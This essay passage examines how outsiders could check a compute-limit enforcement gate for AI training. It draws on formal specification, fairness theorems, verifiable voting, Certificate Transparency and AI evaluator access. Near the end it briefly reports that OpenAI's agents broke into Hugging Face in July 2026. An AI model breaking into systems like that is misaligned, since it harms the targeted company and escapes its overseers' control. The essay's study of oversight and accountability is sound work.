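Another approach is to write the specification in a restricted form of English that a program translates by fixed rules. Gordon and Matskevich (2023), in *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, built a prototype inside Lean. Its dictionary gives every word a grammatical role and a logical meaning. In "four is even", the word "four" stands for the number 4, and "even" for a property of numbers. The word "is" applies the property on its right to what the noun on its left stands for, which gives even(4). The prototype produces a certificate that records how it interpreted each word and combined the meanings.

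Gordon and Matskevich argue that machine learning is unsuitable for translating specifications, because a learned translator leaves no comparable record and nobody can correct how it translates an individual word. Their prototype translated a small sample of specifications from a programming textbook, with minor changes to some sentences. They did not test whether the prototype helped people understand the specifications.

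Controlled English removes the need for an AI translator, but the outsider still depends on whoever wrote the dictionary. "No run exceeds the limit" is only as clear as the dictionary's entry for "run", which is a formula that an expert has to write. Outsiders who can't read the formula could hire their own expert to check that one entry. The capture-the-flag experiment is also a reason for caution, because English wording did not make its participants more accurate. They understood the words but failed to work out everything the rules allowed.

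### Judging cases instead of formulas

Most people find it easier to judge an example than a formula. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, generates several versions of a program and looks for inputs that make them give different outputs. The user picks the right output, and TiCoder discards the versions that don't produce it. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The programs came from benchmarks and were much simpler than an enforcement system, but this is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies here.

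*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies the idea to temporal logic. The user marks short histories as acceptable or not, and each answer eliminates the formulas that disagree with it from a set that may contain millions of candidates. In one example, a robot may pick up an object and then deliver it, but may not do both in the same step. A simulated user gave the answers, so the example doesn't show how accurately real people would answer.

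For the gate, the useful question would be whether a run may use 60 units here and 60 at another site when the limit is 100. The two formulas at the start of this section give different answers, and any customer or legislator could say which answer is right without having a formula translated for them. But software can produce this case only if its formal language has a term for other sites. If the operator's specification mentions only one data centre, every generated example will be set there. Outsiders could approve all of them without learning that other sites were left out, so they need to be able to propose their own cases.

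A second, independently written specification can help in the same way. A failed attempt to prove the two versions equivalent may point to a case where they differ. CLEVER, a set of 161 problems described in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), scores AI-written specifications by requiring a machine-checked proof that they match a reference version. A new law has no reference version, and if two teams both forget about other sites, their specifications will still match.

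### Lawyers and programmers writing together

Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language for statutes, in 2021. A lawyer and a programmer go through a statute and write the code for each article next to its text, so that a reader can compare the two. Statutes often state a general rule and add the exceptions later, and Catala lets the code follow the same order. For the gate, one article might bar any job that takes a run past L, and a later article might exempt runs with a permit. If two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict instead of silently choosing one.

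Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to encode the rules for French family benefits and part of the US federal income tax, and in doing so found a bug in the official implementation of the French benefits. They also reported that working together helped the lawyers and programmers better understand the legislators' intentions. This is good evidence that lawyers can help formalise a law, but it doesn't show that the people whom the law affects could read the result without a lawyer's help.

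An outsider who doesn't read code still has to trust the pair who wrote it, or find another lawyer to check their work. Running a Catala program on their own case and comparing the answer with what they expected helps, and anyone can do it. But the program handles one case at a time, whereas the gate's specification covers every possible sequence of jobs, which is the kind of specification that readers in the capture-the-flag experiment got wrong.

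Catala also suits laws that already amount to calculations. A benefit formula is mostly a calculation, and so is "c + r ≤ L". The phrase "part of the same training run" is not, so the lawyer and the programmer would have to decide what it means before encoding it. Two lawyers might both understand the resulting definition and still disagree about whether it is the right one.

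## Can anyone check that the specification is fair?

A proof can settle some arguments about fairness. If a start-up suspects that the gate has a list of favoured customers, the operator can prove that it has none. But a proof can't settle whether L is too low, because that depends on how much danger people will accept and whose losses count.

### What a proof can establish

Take a complete record of the gate's inputs and exchange two customers' names wherever they appear. If the gate is neutral between the two customers, every job gets the same verdict as before. Let h be the history of earlier jobs, j a new job, and π any exchange of names. Neutrality then means that

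admit(π(h), π(j)) = admit(h, j)

The admission program meets this condition because its test, c + r ≤ L, does not involve names. For a longer program, a tool can follow two copies of the code, one on the original record and one on the exchanged record, and show that they agree at every decision. The operator is one of the names, so the theorem also covers the operator's own jobs if they go through the gate. This condition is stricter than procedural regularity, which requires one rule for everyone but doesn't limit what that rule may depend on.

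A proof can also exclude hidden exceptions, if the specification takes the earlier "if and only if" form with permits added:

the gate admits a job ↔ the job has a permit or c + r ≤ L

A secret maintenance account that skipped the test would let in jobs that meet neither condition, and the proof would fail. If the proof succeeds, permits are the only exception, so an operator who wants to favour friends has to do it through the office that issues them.

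Neural networks can have a similar property. For example, a network's credit score for an applicant might stay the same when the applicant's gender is changed. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) calls this individual fairness. A proof of it can be local, covering the regions around given inputs, or global, covering every input. Verification alone doesn't make an unfair network fairer, so the paper proposes building the property in during training.

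A rule can pass all these tests and still single someone out. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 included a provision for a company incorporated on 13 June 1917 with its headquarters in Bartlesville, Oklahoma. Only Phillips Petroleum fit this description, though the text never named it. The gate's specification could likewise exempt jobs that use a type of chip only the operator owns. Swapping names would not reveal this, but an outsider could find it by checking which real customers meet each condition.

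### A neutral limit and a firm with a head start

Suppose firm A trained a model with 1,000 units of computation the year before the limit of 100 took effect, and firm B is new. The rule has to cover A's old model, and it can do so in several ways without naming any firm.

| Treatment of models trained before the limit | Largest model A can have | Largest model B can have |
|---|---|---|
| Count only later computation | 1,100 units | 100 units |
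| Count earlier computation too | 1,000 units | 100 units |
| Count it, and withdraw every model above the limit | 100 units | 100 units |
| Count it, and give newcomers permits to catch up | 1,000 units | 1,000 units |

None of the four versions favors A or B by name. If B had trained the old model, B would have the advantage. But A trained it, and swapping their names in a proof doesn't give B a trained model. The third version takes away something A made legally. The fourth allows more models of the size the limit was meant to prevent.

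A's advantage may fade. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given model every year, B could match A's old model within four years, using 62.5 units. But A can use the better methods too, and meanwhile it earns money from its old model. American air-pollution law similarly set stricter standards for new power plants than for existing ones, which gave owners a reason to keep old, dirty plants running.

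The operator could turn a view about fairness into a formula, such as "no firm's largest model uses more than twice the computation of any other firm's", and prove that the rules ensure it. People would then argue about whether two is the right number and whether computation is the right thing to compare.

### When two kinds of equal treatment conflict

Even people who agree that a classifier should treat two groups equally may want incompatible things. A well-known case concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed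 that both findings could be true, because four quantities are tied together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the gate, suppose the classifier examines suspicious jobs and blocks those it takes to be pieces of a split training run. Each symbol describes one group of customers:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group's examined jobs that really are pieces of a split run.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of blocked jobs that really are such pieces.
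- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of real pieces that the classifier misses.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of honest jobs that it blocks.

Suppose the classifier examines 1,000 jobs from customers who rent through resellers, with a base rate of 0.5, and 1,000 from customers who rent directly, with a base rate of 0.2. For both groups, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2.

| | Resellers' customers | Direct customers |
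|---|---|---|
| Real pieces of a split run | 500 | 200 |
| Real pieces blocked | 400 | 160 |
| Honest jobs | 500 | 800 |
| Honest jobs blocked | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The 400 correct blocks must make up 80% of all blocks on resellers' customers, so another 100 blocks are wrong, which is a fifth of the group's honest jobs. The same reasoning gives 40 wrong blocks among direct customers' 800 honest jobs, or 5%. An honest customer who rents through a reseller is therefore four times as likely to lose a job as one who rents directly, even though a block is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

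The operator can remove this gap without a better classifier, but only by creating another gap. It could ignore a random three-quarters of the verdicts against resellers' customers. Both groups would then have an FPR of 0.05 and a PPV of 0.8, but the gate would miss 80% of the split jobs that come through resellers. Or it could make the classifier worse for direct customers until their FPR was also 0.20. Both error rates would then be equal across the groups, but half of the blocks on direct customers would be wrong. Unless the base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect, whoever writes the specification has to choose which inequality to accept.

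Which error rate to equalise depends partly on what a verdict leads to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-negative rates may matter most when a positive result only triggers a second look, and equal false-positive rates when it leads to detention. By that reasoning, a gate that blocks jobs outright should equalise false-positive rates, and one that sends them to a human inspector could equalise false-negative rates. In the same work's simulation of 20,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%, no single threshold closed the gap in error rates. A separate threshold for each group could, but a specification that forbids the classifier from considering a customer's group would rule that out.

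Chouldechova also calculates how such a gap affects penalties. If a high-risk verdict increases a penalty by a fixed amount, innocent members of the group with the higher FPR are penalized more on average, by that amount times the difference in FPR. For example, if a wrong block delays a job by 30 days, honest customers of resellers are delayed 4.5 days more on average than honest direct customers.

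The conflict may be mild when base rates are close. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets that found many models that were approximately fair by several conflicting measures at once. But *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that such approximation has limits. If a risk score is meant to be accurate for each group and have the same average in both, the amounts by which it misses these two goals must add up to at least the difference in base rates. That minimum is 0.02 for base rates of 0.22 and 0.20, but 0.3 for the gate's two groups.

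Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, point out that these results treat people's behaviour as fixed. In their model, an authority first equalises the error rates and then adjusts the consequences of a verdict for each group until both groups break the rule equally often. Once the base rates are equal, the conflict disappears. At the gate, resellers' customers could then get a longer suspension than direct customers after the same verdict. Penn and Patty acknowledge this unequal treatment and compare it to fines that rise with income. They also find many circumstances in which the consequences can stay equal.

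None of these rates can be derived from the gate's code, because they depend on how many customers cheat. An operator can either prove a figure relative to a world model or measure it. Measuring it requires knowing which jobs were honest, including those the gate admitted without further checks. Random inspections could show this.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Suppose the limit is 100 units, and two firms each train a model with 60 and then average the two sets of weights into one better model. The rule's drafters never thought about merging models. If the specification defines a run by where its starting weights came from, it will still determine whether the merged model breaks the limit, even though nobody decided whether it should.

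The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed this problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule "open texture". He thought lawmakers couldn't avoid it, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they would want in cases they haven't imagined. When an unforeseen case arises, someone has to weigh the competing interests, which in this example are the peace of the park and the child's pleasure.

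A formal specification removes vagueness in the wording, but not the ignorance that Hart described. It may even hide the problem, because a park keeper who meets a toy car notices that the rule is unclear, while the gate just computes a verdict.

Some people would reply that outsiders fear leaving room for judgement, since an official who can make exceptions can make them for friends. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that authorities need discretion but should confine it, structure it and check it. A specification can do some of this. Suppose a hospital is training a model during an epidemic and needs 5 more units after reaching 98. The rule could let a duty officer grant up to 10 extra units to a run, at most 20 times a year, with a published reason each time. The operator could then prove that no run without a permit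 gets more than 110 units, whatever the officer does, and that the exceptions total at most 200 units a year.

The officer might also need to stop a job that is within the limit but looks dangerous. The specification could make such an order lapse after three days unless a panel confirms it. These bounds limit how much harm a corrupt or careless officer can do. They don't show whether the officer was right to help the hospital and refuse a university, so a person has to review the officer's reasons. The bound can also cause harm if an emergency requires more than 10 units.

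### Public code and the theft from The DAO

In spring 2016, thousands of people put about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, into an investment fund called The DAO. A program with public code ran the fund. According to the fund's website, the code set the terms and no other description could change them.

On 17 June, someone used the code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. When a member made a withdrawal, the program sent the money first and reduced the member's balance afterwards. The attacker wrote a program that requested another withdrawal each time it received a payment, before the balance had changed. The gate would have the same flaw if it started each job before adding r to c.

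An anonymous letter claiming to be from the attacker argued that the withdrawal was legitimate because the code allowed it. Many investors called it theft. People had time to argue because the code held the ether in a new fund for several weeks before anyone could spend it. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, 87% supported reversing the withdrawal, but the voters owned only about a twentieth of all ether. On 20 July most of the people running the network switched to a version that moved the ether to a program from which the investors could reclaim it. A minority kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the withdrawal was never reversed.

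A formal proof would still have helped, because trying to prove that no member could withdraw more than their balance would have exposed the bug before anyone invested. But the case shows that people can read the same code, accept in advance that it is the contract, and still disagree about what is fair when it does something they didn't expect. The people who ran the machines decided the dispute. Those who objected could at least keep a copy of the network that followed the old rule, an option the gate's customers don't have.

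### Who writes the specification

davidad's Open Agency Architecture includes tools for writing a specification together. As Kolly and Segerie describe it, language models called elicitors help people express their wishes in the formal language of the world model. Others look for extreme situations that satisfy every stated wish but would leave people unhappy. Software similar to a Wikipedia page's history records each change to the world model along with stakeholders' approvals, objections and discussions. Another system updates old wishes when the model gains a new concept. If the gate's world model first covered one site and later included others, for example, "no run exceeds L" would need another look. Finally, a bargaining solver calculates how good each plan would be for each stakeholder and chooses one.

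Kolly and Segerie ask who the stakeholders would be. They might be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and someone would have to decide how to represent and weigh them. To see how much this matters, suppose the public and AI developers are choosing a limit using John Nash's bargaining solution, a standard method that multiplies the parties' gains over having no agreement and picks the option with the largest product.

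| Limit | Public's gain | Developers' gain | Product | Product if two developers take part | Product if two public groups take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 8 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| 100 units | 5 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 200 units | 2 | 9 | 18 | 162 | 36 |

With one party each for the developers and the public, the solver picks 100 units. It picks 200 if the developers send two companies with the same interests, and 50 if the public has two representatives. A proof checker could confirm that each calculation was correct, but the result depends on who was invited.

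Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argues that social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, helps make the assumptions behind such methods explicit. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report who defines a safety constraint and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, add that the first collective decision is whether to build the system. They think people should also decide democratically how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. But someone has to choose the council, so the process must eventually rest on an institution that people already accept, such as a parliament.

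ARIA funded research on these questions. In the programme plan, Dalrymple wanted processes for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether to deploy or publish each new system. His 2024 call for proposals offered £3.4 million of the programme's £59 million. One open problem it listed was how to draw up a societal risk curve, which sets how often people will tolerate accidents that kill at least a given number. ARIA chose six teams, whose subjects include AI that follows the law, public deliberation about specifications, and ways to combine people's safety preferences. Ammann kept this work when she changed the programme's direction in 2026. She wants specifications that reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

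### A mathematical test for collective consent

In September 2026, the project on combining safety preferences published *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when society should count as consenting to an option. Each voter ranks the options and marks those they find acceptable. An option may fail because too few voters accept it, because it disproportionately burdens a minority, or because a clearly better option exists.

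A group, even a minority, can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all rank enough of the other options above it. In the basic version, a quarter of the voters must prefer more than three-quarters of the options to the one they want to block. If there are ten possible rules for the gate, a united quarter of the voters can therefore block the two it likes least. Under a simple majority rule, it could block neither if everyone else accepted them.

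Dong and colleagues recommend a version in which a group's power to block an option depends on how many voters accept it. A group can block an option if the ratio of its members to the voters who accept the option is greater than the share of options that the members do not all prefer to it. If the other three-quarters accept all ten rules, the united quarter can block three of them. An option also fails if fewer than half of the voters accept it.

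They tested their methods on five datasets. In one, people had ranked AI answers to ethical questions in 319 votes. In 50 of those votes, the majority rule let through an option that a minority should have been able to block. In 52, the basic minority veto let through an option that fewer than half accepted. The recommended version did neither in any of the datasets. It sometimes let through contested options when everyone accepted another, but adding a step that compares options in pairs fixed this.

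The results assume that voters are honest about their preferences, and none of the datasets is about an enforcement system. The method also takes the list of options as given. Suppose the operator adds ten absurd rules to the original ten, and the minority dislikes them even more than the rules it wanted to block. Under the recommended version, a united quarter of voters can now block at most six of the 20 rules, and all six will be absurd ones. The vote would be valid, and anyone could check the count, but the minority would have lost its protection. Outsiders therefore need a say in drafting the options as well as a vote.

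### Changing the rule and appealing a decision

If φ is easy to change, it gives outsiders little security, because a fair φ today may be unfair next month, but making it very hard to change preserves its authors' mistakes. The earlier arrangement in which several parties hold keys to software updates could also protect φ, though someone would still have to decide who gets a key. If the operator, a regulator and a rival must all agree, any one of them can keep an unfair rule in place. The installer can also enforce conditions that a proof can cover, such as 60 days' public notice before a change, or a ban on applying a new limit to jobs already admitted.

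A customer who appeals against a block may claim that the gate misapplied the rule, that the classifier got the facts wrong, or that the rule is bad. The gate's records and proofs can settle the first claim. A claim about the facts requires evidence, so the customer may have to show a panel the details of its job. A complaint about the rule can succeed only if someone who hears it can change φ.

Under Australia's "robodebt" scheme, from 2016 the government looked for overpaid welfare benefits by dividing people's annual income evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in half a year, then claimed benefits while out of work, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. Anyone could check the arithmetic, but in 2017 members of the appeals tribunal began to rule that such averages could not prove a debt. The government kept using the method on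 other people. It conceded only in 2019, after a case reached the Federal Court, and in 2020 it promised refunds for about 470,000 debts. To prevent this, a successful appeal against the gate's rule should trigger a review of every decision made on the same ground.

### Checking a rule without being able to refuse it

Suppose the start-up can check everything about the gate but has no vote, no key and no other data centre to use. Some would say that checking is still very useful, because the start-up can plan around a limit that it knows will not change without notice, and it knows that its competitors face the same limit. It can also show a court or a newspaper exactly what the rule does. The historian E. P. Thompson made a related argument about harsh eighteenth-century English laws in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975). He wrote that the laws served the rulers but also restrained them, because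 rulers who claimed to act by law had to be seen to follow it.

In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume disputed some philosophers' claim that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared it to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, although he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Letting the passenger inspect the ship's instruments and read its orders would not turn his staying into consent. Checkable enforcement can also leave people worse off, because those under a bad law often rely on officials to overlook minor breaches, and a gate that provably never makes exceptions takes that relief away.

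Both arguments are right about different things. Checking protects people from an operator that breaks its own rule, which was the outsiders' original fear, but it doesn't give the operator a right to impose the rule. Checking is also more useful to those who can refuse the rule. A rival state that finds an unfair clause can withhold its key or leave the agreement, so the people writing φ have a reason to listen to it before they finish, and much less reason to listen to the start-up.

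φ could expire every two years unless the groups it affects vote to renew it, which would give the start-up some of that power. The operator can prove that the gate enforces the expiry date, but whoever writes φ still has to decide what the gate does if the vote fails. If the gate admits every job, customers who want no limit can remove it by voting against renewal. If the gate refuses every job without a permit, a failed vote benefits firms that already have permits or trained their models before the limit began.

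## Who does the checking, and has public checking produced trust where it was tried?

A check restrains an operator only if somebody does it. Most people affected by the gate will never download a proof and will instead hear from someone else that it passed. Three computer scientists argued in 1979 that people would have no good reason to believe such a report.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a mathematical proof persuades people through what other mathematicians do with it. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues and reconsiders it if they are unconvinced. Referees read the written version, and later readers restate it, generalise it and use it in their own proofs. Any of them may find a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory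 results about the same mathematical object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group backed down only after a third team's proof supported the Americans.

De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs would never go through this process because they are so long and dull that nobody would read or reuse them. They imagined a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the word "VERIFIED". The programmer still doesn't know what the program will do outside the limits of its specification. They also feared that people who trust a proof would remove other safeguards, making any failure worse. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, had already left out handling for some errors, reasoning that verified programs should not have those errors. The gate's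 operator could be similarly tempted to switch off its run-time monitor.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted in 1979 that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real program, but seL4, CompCert and xv6 have since proved them wrong. *QED at Large* (2020) adds that verifying CompCert increased people's confidence both in the compiler and in the software it compiles. In *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009), Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan recall a 1979 reply that compared verifiers to compilers, whose machine code people rely on without reading. They add that some theorems may have no short proof for people to discuss. Reviewers spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres, and concluded that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then set out to have a computer check it. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979),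 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport complained that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had compared sensible engineering without verification to a version of verification that only naive advocates defended.

One of the 1979 objections still holds. People's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal too. Asperti and colleagues accept that showing a program correct takes both an informal and a formal step, and people still have to read and check the informal one.

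*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes what can happen when those readers are missing. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. The proofs took up 20.6 MB, while the statements that people had to read took up only 55.6 KB. But the statements relied on 218 definitions written for the release, and a reader would have to compare each one with the standard meaning. OpenAI presented one result as a refutation of a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Within a day, a critique claimed that the counterexample lacked a required property. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, and other people noted that it seemed machine-written. Four weeks later the dispute was still open, and Kallel and El Louadi had found no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223-line statement and explained what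 it meant. OpenAI's records listed the release as reviewed by AI agents.

OpenAI had announced another result in May, without a proof of this kind. On the same day, five mathematicians published a version they had checked themselves, and other mathematicians accepted it within weeks. Two cases from one company are weak evidence, and the records don't rule out that a human read the August statements. But the contrast supports a narrower version of the 1979 argument, that a machine can replace the people who read a proof but not the people who read the statement it proves. A rival state can pay specialists to read the gate's specification, but a start-up may have to hope that others will read it.

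### How a voter can check an election

Of the cases where people have tried public checking on a large scale, electronic voting is the closest to the gate. In both, software makes decisions that matter to people with opposing interests, those people may distrust whoever runs it, and some of the data must stay secret.

A voting system is software-independent if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. A machine that prints a paper ballot can meet this condition if voters inspect the ballot and officials compare the paper with the electronic count. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) describes end-to-end verifiability as a stronger aim that also removes reliance on hardware, vendors and election staff. It involves checking what the software did for errors, so nobody has to prove that the software is correct. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable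 Voting Systems* (2016) divides end-to-end verifiability into three checks, which work as follows in one common design.

1. **Cast as intended.** The machine encrypts the voter's choice and prints a fingerprint of the result. The voter then either casts the ballot or challenges it. After a challenge, the machine must reveal the random numbers it used, so that another computer can repeat the encryption and compare. The voter discards the challenged ballot and starts again. Since the machine prints the fingerprint before it learns which ballots voters will challenge, it can't cheat only on the others.
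2. **Recorded as cast.** The voter looks for the fingerprint on a public list of encrypted ballots.
3. **Tallied as recorded.** Anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof that the announced result matches the listed ballots.

One competent observer can check the tally for the whole country, but voters have to check their own ballots, though they can pool their evidence. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021) considers designs in which a voter can reach only limited confidence, such as 50%, that the system encrypted their ballot honestly. If ten voters who trust each other each have an independent 50% chance of catching a dishonest system, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

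### How many people check

Few voters check their votes in large elections. In the 2015 state election in New South Wales, about 1.7% of those who voted online or by telephone used the vote-checking service. In Estonia, voters have usually checked around 4% or 5% of online votes. *Towards end-to-end verifiable online voting* (2019) reports much higher rates in small binding ballots whose organisers invited people to check after voting closed, with 503 checks on 942 votes in one ballot and 148 on 315 in another.

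A low rate can still be enough. Let v be the share of voters who check and m the number of altered ballots. If the checkers are a random sample, the chance that at least one altered ballot gets checked is

1 − (1 − v)ᵐ

If 1% of voters check their ballots and someone alters 300, the chance that at least one altered ballot is checked is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This chance doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, so a small share of voters can protect millions of others by checking.

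The formula fails if a cheat can predict who will check. If a corrupt system altered only the ballots of people who had never used the checking service, v might be close to zero. Checking also gives little protection when a few votes decide the result, because the chance of detecting fraud that alters 30 ballots is only 26%.

People may also look at their ballots without noticing an error. In 2020, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues set up a mock polling place with machines that changed one choice on every printed ballot. Without special prompting, only 40% of participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. So v in the formula has to be the share of voters who would both notice an error and report it. Officials must also act on the reports. With 300 altered ballots and v at 1%, they would receive three reports on average. If they investigate only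 after five, the chance of an investigation drops to about 18%.

The gate has a further problem that elections mostly avoid, because a customer whose forbidden training run gets through will keep quiet. A voter whose ballot has been changed has good reason to complain, and so does a customer whose job the gate wrongly blocks. But when the gate lets a forbidden run through, v is zero, however many other customers check their own records. To catch these runs, outsiders would need a check that covers everybody's jobs at once, like the tally check, and inspections to confirm that the records are genuine.

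### The flaws in the Swiss system

In February 2019, Swiss Post published the source code of a new internet voting system from the Spanish company Scytl and offered rewards for breaking it. Swiss rules already required the supplier to provide security proofs. In March, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague announced a serious flaw, which other researchers had also found independently.

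To protect secrecy, the system's servers shuffled the encrypted votes, and each server had to prove that it had not changed any. The proof relied on an algebraic version of the commitments described earlier as sealed envelopes. In a simplified version, the commitment to a value m is m + a × r, where r is a random secret and nobody is supposed to know a. Suppose someone who controls a server knows that a is 5. They can commit to 10 with r = 3, which gives 25, and later claim that they committed to 15 with r = 2, which also gives 25. The Swiss software did not prevent someone who controlled a server from knowing its equivalent of a, so that person could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed.

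The researchers soon found two more flaws. One let a server turn valid votes into nonsense, again with a proof that passed. The other affected individual voters' checks and was also in the older version that some cantons were already using. Swiss Post suspended that version before the national vote in May. In June the government put aside its plan to make online voting a regular option, and in July Swiss Post abandoned the old system. It then developed and published a new one and kept paying people who found faults. Independent experts reviewed the new system for the government. Three cantons resumed online voting in June 2023, for a limited share of voters.

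Public checking worked here, because outsiders found the flaw in the shuffle before the new version of the voting system had counted any votes in a Swiss election. At first this produced well-founded distrust, and the government allowed online voting again only after four years of repairs and review. A handful of cryptographers found errors that proofs and official procedures had missed and that an ordinary Swiss voter could not have found.

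### A standard for people without expertise

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) held that relying on specialists is not enough for elections, and that every citizen must be able to verify the central steps "reliably and without any special prior technical knowledge". The case concerned the 2005 federal election, in which voting machines from the Dutch company Nedap had recorded votes only electronically.

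Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes great effort and is likely to be discovered, whereas one error or manipulation in software can affect every machine that runs it. Official tests of sample machines could not make up for citizens' inability to check. Publishing the source code would not help much either, because only specialists could evaluate it. The court would have accepted a machine that also printed each vote on paper for the voter to see. Its summary, *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), leaves open whether other technical methods could satisfy the requirement. According to NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, the ruling did not ban voting machines entirely but effectively ended their use in the country.

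By this standard, a published Lean proof would be little better than published source code. The gate could meet the standard for its arithmetic by sending each customer a statement, like an electricity bill, that lists the jobs counted towards a run, the units each used, the total and the limit. Anyone could add up the numbers, and customers could confirm them against a meter that somebody else owned. The statement could also explain in plain language why the classifier linked two jobs, and a customer could dispute the reason before a panel. But the gate would fail a strict version of the standard, because no layperson can confirm that a rack of chips has no second, hidden gate, or that a competitor's jobs went through the same checks.

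The ruling is about German elections, and courts let regulators rely on experts in many other fields. But the ruling's reasoning about software still applies to the gate, where one error can affect every customer at once.

Defenders of verifiable voting reply that citizens can reasonably rely on competing experts. Benaloh (2015), in *End-to-end verifiability*, writes that voters may check the evidence themselves or rely on others they choose. A party that lost the election can send its own cryptographer, who would gain a reputation by finding a fault. Even with paper ballots, nobody watches every polling station, so each voter relies on other people for most of the count.

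Relying on experts is a good answer if they are free to look and outsiders are free to choose them. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* includes that freedom of choice in its definition. But someone who doubts every available cryptographer has no alternative, unlike someone who doubts a paper count and can watch the next one. Experts can also make the same mistakes, especially if they all ask the same AI models. A reasonable minimum for the gate would be to let any affected group appoint a checker whom the operator can't reject, with public money paying for checkers when a group can't afford one.

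### A few watchers who can impose consequences

Certificate Transparency, a system that protects websites, has relied on a small number of checkers for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate from one of the many companies and agencies that browsers trust to confirm identities. Any of these issuers can produce a certificate for any site. In 2011, someone broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created a false certificate for Google, which attackers then used to spy on people in Iran.

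Google's engineers responded by designing public logs of certificates, which work like the software transparency logs described earlier. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates from publicly trusted issuers unless they come with signed promises from log operators to include them. Ordinary users never look at the logs, but site owners and a few specialised services do. Owners can easily recognise false entries because they know which certificates they requested.

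In 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec first reported a few improper test certificates, and further investigation found many more. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate. In January 2017 a researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improper certificates in the logs. Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business that year.

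This worked because browser makers could act on the evidence. If Chrome rejects an issuer's certificates, the issuer loses customers. That gives a few browser makers great power over issuers, and an enforcement system would need somebody with similar power over the operator. A chip maker could refuse to license new chips to the operator, or a rival state could withhold its key to the next update. Publication achieves less when nobody is watching closely. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian issuer created 12 unauthorised certificates for an internet address belonging to the American company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring missed them, and the company learned of them only in September 2025.

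A public log of the gate's permits would suit this kind of checking, because competitors would read it closely and recognise a permit for a firm that didn't qualify. The log would not show runs that the operator let through without a permit.

### What AI developers offer outsiders in late 2026

Developers of leading AI models mostly ask the public to rely on reports and auditors. The oldest kind of report is the system card, a company's published account of how it tested its own model. Outside evaluators also test models, but often under conditions the company sets. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

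Pressure for closer scrutiny grew after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that they pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

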